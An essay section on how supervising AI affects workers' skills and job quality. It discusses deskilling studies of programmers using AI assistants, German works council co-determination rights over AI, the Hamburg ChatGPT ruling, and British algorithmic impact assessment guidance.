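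Bainbridge argued that designers automate a plant partly because they consider human operators unreliable, but then leave the operators the tasks they could not automate. Usually this means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. People are bad at watching closely for long when almost nothing happens. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and the operator needs them most when something unusual has gone wrong. The better the system works, the less practice the operator gets, so Bainbridge thought that the most successful automation might need the most spending on training.

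She also pointed out that the damage may come late. The first people to supervise an automated plant had previously run it by hand and still had those skills, but their successors would not. Yusuf wrote code for twelve years before he had agents, and he recognised the appointment bug because he had once spent a weekend repairing a similar one. His colleague Lotte, who joined last year, has used agents since her first day. An employer that considered only Yusuf when answering the deskilling question in the EU's assessment list would see no problem.

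Yusuf has more time than a control room operator, who may have minutes to prevent an explosion. He can leave a pull request until tomorrow and ask an agent to explain the difficult part. He also has plenty to read, so his problem is more likely to be overload than having too little to watch. Bainbridge's point about skills applies to software engineers better than her point about attention.

### Learning a library and finding growths

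Lotte's situation is easier to test because researchers can give people something new to learn. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to do two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

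The group with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group averaged 67 per cent, according to Anthropic's summary. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test the skill Yusuf used to catch the problem with two patients and one slot. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

Results varied a lot with how people used the AI:

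| Use of the AI | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 24 | 86 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 24 | 68 |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 | 65 |
| Had it write everything | 19.5 | 39 |
| Started with a few questions, then handed over more and more | 22 | 35 |
| Kept asking it to find and fix errors | 31 | 24 |

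This table is weak evidence because it divides about 26 people into six groups, and they chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. But other trials found similar patterns. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one with 211 participants in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on later tests taken without AI, mainly among those who had used it to explain concepts. In another set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI lowered how well people later performed without it, mainly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

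Shen and Tamkin did their study at Anthropic, which has no obvious commercial interest in finding that AI hinders learning. The study's main limitation is that people took the quiz right after a single short session. A working engineer who uses Trio every week for a year might catch up, or might keep delegating to AI and never learn it.

The experiment is about failing to acquire a skill. There is less evidence that experts lose a skill they already have, and the best-known example comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of such loss in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). The study compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors carried out without AI before and after their four Polish centres introduced it to help find growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into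 cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the change and in 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months after.

If the patients were similar, the doctors missed adenomas in about six more people out of every hundred. That would be serious, but the patients may have differed, since they weren't randomly assigned and the two periods fell in different seasons. Three months is also a short time for a specialist to forget what an adenoma looks like, so if the effect is real, the doctors may instead have become less attentive when working without the AI. That would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge.

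### Whether engineers still need the old skills

Some engineers think this worry is backward-looking. One at Anthropic argued that getting rusty matters only if coding goes back to the way it was, which he did not expect. Others compared agents to earlier changes in programming. Most programmers today cannot manage memory by hand, because modern languages do it for them, and few miss it. They have learned other skills instead, just as people who work with agents are learning to write good specifications and to divide a project among several agents.

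This is a fair point about typing code, which Shen and Tamkin also expect to matter less. But a programming language follows fixed rules, so an engineer can rely on it without checking each result. An agent has to fill in what the engineer left out. Yusuf never specified which slot the software should secure first, so the agent chose, and somebody had to notice that the choice was bad.

A more practical answer is to let software do the checking. Fatigue doesn't affect automated tests, and He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality when human review became rarer. As agents improve, human review may also start to do more harm than good, as Nadia's review did with the hiring software. It would make sense for Yusuf's company to stop manually reviewing trivial changes, such as a spelling correction on a button.

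Tests only cover the cases somebody thought of, though. The agent's tests for the appointment feature all passed because each involved a single patient. A test with two patients would have revealed the bug, but thinking of that test takes much the same knowledge as spotting the problem in the code. An agent that misunderstands a specification may also write tests that confirm its misunderstanding.

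Engineers could also stop reading code and instead check whether the software does what it should, which is closer to having a human on the loop than in it. Yusuf would then look at how many patients move their appointments successfully and how many phone the dentist to complain. This works for faults that show up in use, but much less well for a security hole that exposes patients' dental records, because everything may look fine until someone exploits it. A security engineer at Anthropic described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", and needed experience to see the danger.

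So the old skills will probably matter for fewer changes and fewer people, but those changes may be the important ones. Some evidence suggests that experience still helps. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of about 160,000 developers, covering the period up to the end of 2024, in which less experienced developers used AI most but experienced developers made the productivity gains. A study by He and colleagues, using more recent data, found similar gains for junior and senior engineers, but it counted pull requests, which an engineer can submit without being able to judge them.

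### When checking AI is worth doing

Editors, head chefs and film directors spend much of their time judging and correcting what others produce, and many of them love it, so supervising is not inferior work in itself. Yusuf's new job is partly like theirs. He talks to the dentists, decides what the feature should do, rejects what isn't good enough and later sees patients use the finished feature. He writes less code than before, but he follows a piece of work from the first request to the result. Jonas could no longer do that once he only approved drafts.

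Suppose the company gives Lotte a different job. She reviews 40 pull requests a day from other people's agents, with 12 minutes for each. She did not choose the features, does not meet the customers and rarely hears what happened to the changes she approved. She and Yusuf both nominally supervise AI, but her job is closer to that of Liis, who confirmed fraud flags for the ride-hailing platform, than to his.

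It also matters whether her judgement makes a difference. If she catches a serious mistake every week, she may be proud of that even though the rest of the work is dull. If she has neither the time nor the knowledge to find mistakes, her approval is a formality, and she will probably notice. The two aims in the EU guidelines support each other here, because the time, skill and authority that make oversight effective also give the overseer a reason to care about it.

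Mentoring is one benefit of supervising people that is harder to replace. A senior engineer who patiently corrects a junior colleague's code helps that person become a better engineer and may work with them for years, while correcting an agent only fixes the code. One of Anthropic's engineers found correcting Claude more fun because he could be pickier with it than with a person, but others missed working with people.

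The company could deal with some of this by having Lotte build one small feature a month without agents and asking Yusuf to review it with her. She would learn how things break, he would have someone to teach, and in five years the company would still have people who can check an agent's work. Both of them would get less done each month, though. The company may also hesitate because Lotte could take her skills to a competitor, which would gain a reviewer without having to train one.

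Yusuf and Lotte cannot easily make this arrangement on their own. Some engineers at Anthropic occasionally solve a problem without Claude to stay sharp, but only when their deadlines leave time. At a company that counts merged pull requests, anyone who writes code by hand will fall behind colleagues who don't, so Yusuf and Lotte would first have to persuade whoever sets the target.

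## German workplaces: giving workers a say before AI is introduced

Employees can also persuade their employer as a group, before it sets a target or buys the software. In Germany, they usually do this through a works council. The staff of a workplace elect the council, and the employer needs its consent for some decisions.

In a fictional example, Heike chairs the works council at a company in Kassel that makes and repairs industrial dishwashers. The company wants to buy AI that assigns repairs to its 60 technicians, predicts how long each repair should take and reports anyone who is often late. At six repairs a day and 220 working days a year, the software will make 79,200 predictions a year. If it leaves out the time needed to carry tools upstairs in buildings without a lift, where one repair in ten takes place, it will allow too little time for 7,920 repairs a year. A reviewer would have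 to find these cases one by one, but Heike could get the company to fix the rule once, before it starts using the software.

### What a works council can do about AI

In 2020 a commission of the German parliament concluded that labour rights needed updating to keep the balance between workers and employers as AI spread, according to FGvW's *Artificial Intelligence and German labor rights*. A year later, parliament added AI to three provisions of the Works Constitution Act, which JD Supra's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker* lists as sections 80(3), 90(1) and 95(2a). The most powerful right, in section 87, is much older and does not mention AI. How much each right is worth depends on what happens when the two sides disagree:

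| Right | What it covers | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Information and consultation (section 90) | Plans to use AI in work processes | The employer decides |
| Outside expert (section 80) | Help with assessing AI | A labour court can settle the dispute |
| Co-determination on monitoring (section 87) | Technical devices that can monitor behaviour or performance | A conciliation committee decides |
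| Consent to selection guidelines (section 95) | Criteria for hiring, transfers and dismissals, even if AI helped to write them | A conciliation committee decides |

Section 90 requires the company, while it is still planning, to tell the works council about the repair software and discuss how the technicians' work will change. As with the consultation in the EU's assessment list, management does not have to act on what it hears.

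A works council normally has to show that it needs an outside expert. If it has to assess the introduction or use of AI, the law now assumes that need, as Luther's *The implications of mobile working and artificial intelligence for works constitution law* explains. The council must still agree with the company on who the expert is and what the advice will cost, and the company pays.

Section 87 covers devices "designed" to monitor employees, but German courts have long applied it to any device that *can* monitor them, whatever the employer intends. The repair software records who is late, so the company needs the works council's consent to use it. If the two sides can't agree, the matter goes to a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair, who breaks ties. Footnote 13 of the 2018 draft guidelines, which would have let workers decide collectively how AI operates,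 had no such way to settle disagreements.

Heike might agree to the software if managers see delays only for whole teams, nobody receives a warning because of them, and both sides review the results after six months. She can negotiate over which minutes the company counts, whereas Marcus, the HR reviewer in Fresno, could only correct Denise's 41 minutes.

However, this power depends on whether the AI monitors workers, not on how it affects the quality of their work. Suppose the company instead bought AI that showed technicians which part to replace and stored no data about them. The technicians would no longer need to diagnose faults, which may be the best part of their job. Heike would have little more than a right to be consulted.

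### The Hamburg decision on ChatGPT

A works council at a global maker of medical technology found another limit. The company had invited staff to use ChatGPT and similar tools at work and had put guidelines on its intranet. Staff had to open private accounts in a web browser and pay any costs themselves. The company did not know who used the tools or for what. In December 2023 the works council asked the company to block the tools until the two sides had an agreement on AI, and then applied for a temporary injunction.

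The Hamburg Labour Court refused on 16 January 2024. Fingerle and Schubert (2024) describe how it dealt with the three rights the works council had invoked, all from section 87:

- *Conduct.* A works council can co-decide rules on how employees behave at the workplace, but not instructions on how to do the work. The court put the ChatGPT guidelines in the second group.
- *Monitoring.* The providers of the tools collected the data, and the employer had no access to them. The browser also recorded usage, but an existing agreement already covered it.
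- *Health.* The works council had not shown any specific risk to employees.

The ruling on monitoring is reasonable, since records that the employer cannot see pose little risk to staff. The ruling on conduct matters more for meaningful work, because if guidelines on using AI count only as instructions about how to work, the works council has no co-determination right over which tasks the employer wants people to give to a chatbot.

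HR Policy Association (2024), an American employers' group, concluded that companies in Germany can avoid negotiating over generative AI if they do not monitor its use. They must leave staff to use private accounts, install nothing locally, not monitor network traffic and have no contract with OpenAI for log data. A serious drawback is that the company also gives up control over which confidential documents its staff paste into those accounts. Fingerle and Schubert expect a different result where the employer provides the accounts and can evaluate their use, as with Microsoft Office 365. An employer that wants to oversee how its staff use AI will therefore usually have to negotiate.

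The decision came from a court of first instance in urgent proceedings, and eight months later Orrick's *AI and German Co-Determination* (2024) noted that there was still little case law. The decision doesn't help Heike's employer, whose software reports on the technicians by name.

### How companies and works councils deal with AI in practice

In 2025, Krzywdzinski and Wotschack surveyed managers at 440 German companies with at least 50 employees, and works council members at 233 of them, for *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (2026). They found that in some companies, management regularly involves the works council when it introduces technology. In others it does not, and the two sides argue about how long a pilot project may last, whether the works council may bring in outside expertise, and what happens to performance data.

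A pilot with no end date can turn into normal operation before anyone has agreed to it. An AI application is also easiest to abandon at the pilot stage. Twenty-one companies said they had abandoned one in human resources after a pilot, and 40 said they had abandoned one in IT.

Four companies reported a special agreement on AI in 2024, compared with 31 in the somewhat larger survey a year later. Most companies still have none, though some may rely on their general IT agreements, which are also becoming more common.

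The managers also said what their companies did with the time AI saved, which is what Clara's chance to write more features depends on. Among companies that used AI and saw productivity gains, 68 per cent used them to create more challenging jobs and 47 per cent to make work less intense, while 40 per cent cut staff. These are managers' own descriptions, and works council members were somewhat more likely than managers to expect a loss of discretion. All the companies had a works council, so the survey can't show whether having one affected these results.

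### The OECD experiment in three German firms

In *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, Milanez (2025) tested for the OECD whether consultation can produce a system that is better for both workers and employers. In the experiment, workers at three German manufacturing firms took part in a simulation of an algorithmic management system, which was altered in ways that affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives consulted each other about the design.

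For the firm and its workers both to gain, they have to find a feature that improves the job without reducing output much. If software sets the pace of an assembly line, slowing the line helps the workers but lowers the firm's output. Letting workers choose the order of their tasks might help them and cost the firm almost nothing, but a manager who has never worked on the line may not think of it.

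The consultations showed that participants can agree on a design that, in their view, keeps the firm's productivity gains and improves workers' jobs. But people who have just negotiated a design have some reason to think well of it. Aloisi and De Stefano don't mention that this was the participants' own judgement when they write that consultation "preserved productivity gains while improving job quality". Measurements of output and strain over several months in a working factory would be stronger evidence. A manager also risks less by accepting a gentler system in a simulation than in a plant with orders to fill.

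The experiment varied only the system. To show that consultation itself makes the difference, researchers would need to compare consulted groups with similar groups that received a new system without being consulted.

Three firms are enough to show that such an agreement is possible, but too few to show how often to expect one. Even if all three had succeeded and were a random sample of German manufacturers, the true success rate could be well below half. If consultation worked in only 37 per cent of firms, all three would still succeed about one time in twenty, since 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is about 0.05. The sample probably wasn't random either, because a firm where management and works council have a poor relationship is unlikely to volunteer for an experiment on consultation. Milanez calls for more participants, sectors and countries.

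In the OECD's six-country survey of managers, almost two-thirds of firms already consulted workers or their representatives in some way about algorithmic management. The OECD says more research is needed to measure how well consultation and other safeguards work.

### The case for bargaining over design and targets

Aloisi and De Stefano want collective bargaining over these systems, not just consultation. One of their worries is that employers may set higher output targets because AI is supposed to save time, although workers spend part of that time checking and correcting what it produces.

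Suppose a dishwasher repair used to take 75 minutes, and an AI diagnosis saves 15. The company sets a new target of 60 minutes, but the technician needs 10 minutes to check the diagnosis, so the repair takes 70. With six repairs a day, he falls an hour behind, and the easiest way to catch up is to stop checking. Heike has no general right to co-decide how much work the company demands, although she can negotiate over the software that measures it and over performance-based pay. A collective agreement could include the 10 minutes in the target.

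*Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Good Work* (2020), by the German trade union confederation DGB, sets out a full procedure that builds on the EU expert group's assessment list. Management and employees first agree on what the AI is for and where their aims conflict. They then settle what to require of the supplier, how to use employees' data, how jobs will change and which decisions stay with people. Starting with the purpose is sensible because if a company has put in writing that it wants its technicians to make fewer wasted journeys, it will find it harder to use the same data next year to pick out the slow ones.

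The DGB would also bar employers from issuing warnings or taking other action under labour law based on the AI's surveillance or predictions. A human would always make the final decision on hiring, instructions and dismissals. Its questions include whether employees will have more or less freedom in how they do their work, which the Act's rule on monitoring does not cover, and whether the company plans a complaints board whose members the employees' representatives choose. Such a board would be more independent than a reviewer like Marcus, whom the employer appoints.

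*Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management* (Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues, 2025) found that bargaining is more effective where employers cannot easily avoid it, where the law or other institutions support a collective voice for workers, and where unions include less protected workers. If Heike's company can pass its repairs to a subcontractor that has no works council, she'll have to be careful about what she asks for.

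### What employers object to

Employers' best practical argument against giving workers a say first is probably that it causes delay. AI products change every few months, and a dispute that reaches the conciliation committee can take about as long, while a competitor without a works council can start immediately. A framework agreement can reduce the delay by allowing harmless updates and requiring new talks only when, for example, the software starts to collect more data on individuals. At one large German telecoms company, management has agreed to consult the works council before buying new technology and to disclose its digitalisation plans two years ahead.

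Conflict is also common. *Digitale und ökologische Transformation, betriebliche Konfliktfelder und die Rolle von Betriebsräten* (Stettes, 2024), a study from an employer-funded institute, reports that 56 per cent of companies introducing new processes through digital or environmental investment had internal conflicts over the reorganisation. But this figure includes quarrels among employees, and a company without a works council may have the same conflicts later, when people resign or quietly avoid the new system. In the OECD's survey, staff resistance was the second most common reason, after cost, that managers in Germany and four other countries gave for not adopting algorithmic management.

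Negotiating costs money too. If an expert charges €15,000 to examine the repair software, the company pays €250 for each of its 60 technicians. A company with 5,000 would pay €3 each, so the burden falls mainly on smaller firms.

Confidentiality is a weaker argument, at least in Germany, because works council members and their experts must legally keep business secrets. A supplier may still refuse to explain its software to anyone, but then the employer can't oversee the software properly either.

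The objection in principle is that owners risk their money and should be free to run the business, a freedom the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises. A works council also answers only to the current staff. If its members were experienced people like Gareth, the call-centre agent who gained little from the suggestion tool, they might oppose a tool that mostly helps newcomers. These are good reasons not to give works councils a veto over every use of AI. They are weaker against co-determination on monitoring, where employees' privacy and jobs are at stake and the conciliation committee must also consider the company's interests.

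### Workplaces without a works council

Many German employees, especially in small firms, have no works council because nobody has organised an election. Britain has no comparable system. The Institute for the Future of Work, a British research organisation, published the *Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2023) with funding from the country's data protection regulator. This guidance is meant to help employers and engineers involve workers in designing and introducing algorithmic systems, and a companion toolkit sets out ten dimensions of "good work".

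According to IFOW's case study for the British government, the employer first names the people accountable for the system and gets the necessary information from the supplier. It then decides whether the system needs a full assessment. If so, the employer works with staff to identify risks, records how it will reduce them, and keeps monitoring the system once it is in use. The guidance also encourages employers to set up and pay for a permanent forum where accountable managers and workforce representatives can challenge the system and have it changed.

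Rhian's broadband company in Cardiff could have used such a forum before it began scoring calls. Her colleagues might have asked the supplier to test the software on Welsh accents, and the company could have kept the scores from affecting pay until it had the test results.

The assessment is voluntary, though, and no conciliation committee settles disagreements between the forum and management. An employer could also fill the forum with staff who rarely object, unless it lets workers elect their own representatives. The process relies on a technical audit, but the guidance does not specify how to choose a good auditor. A company that intends to honour the forum's decisions could write them into its employment contracts so that Rhian could enforce them.
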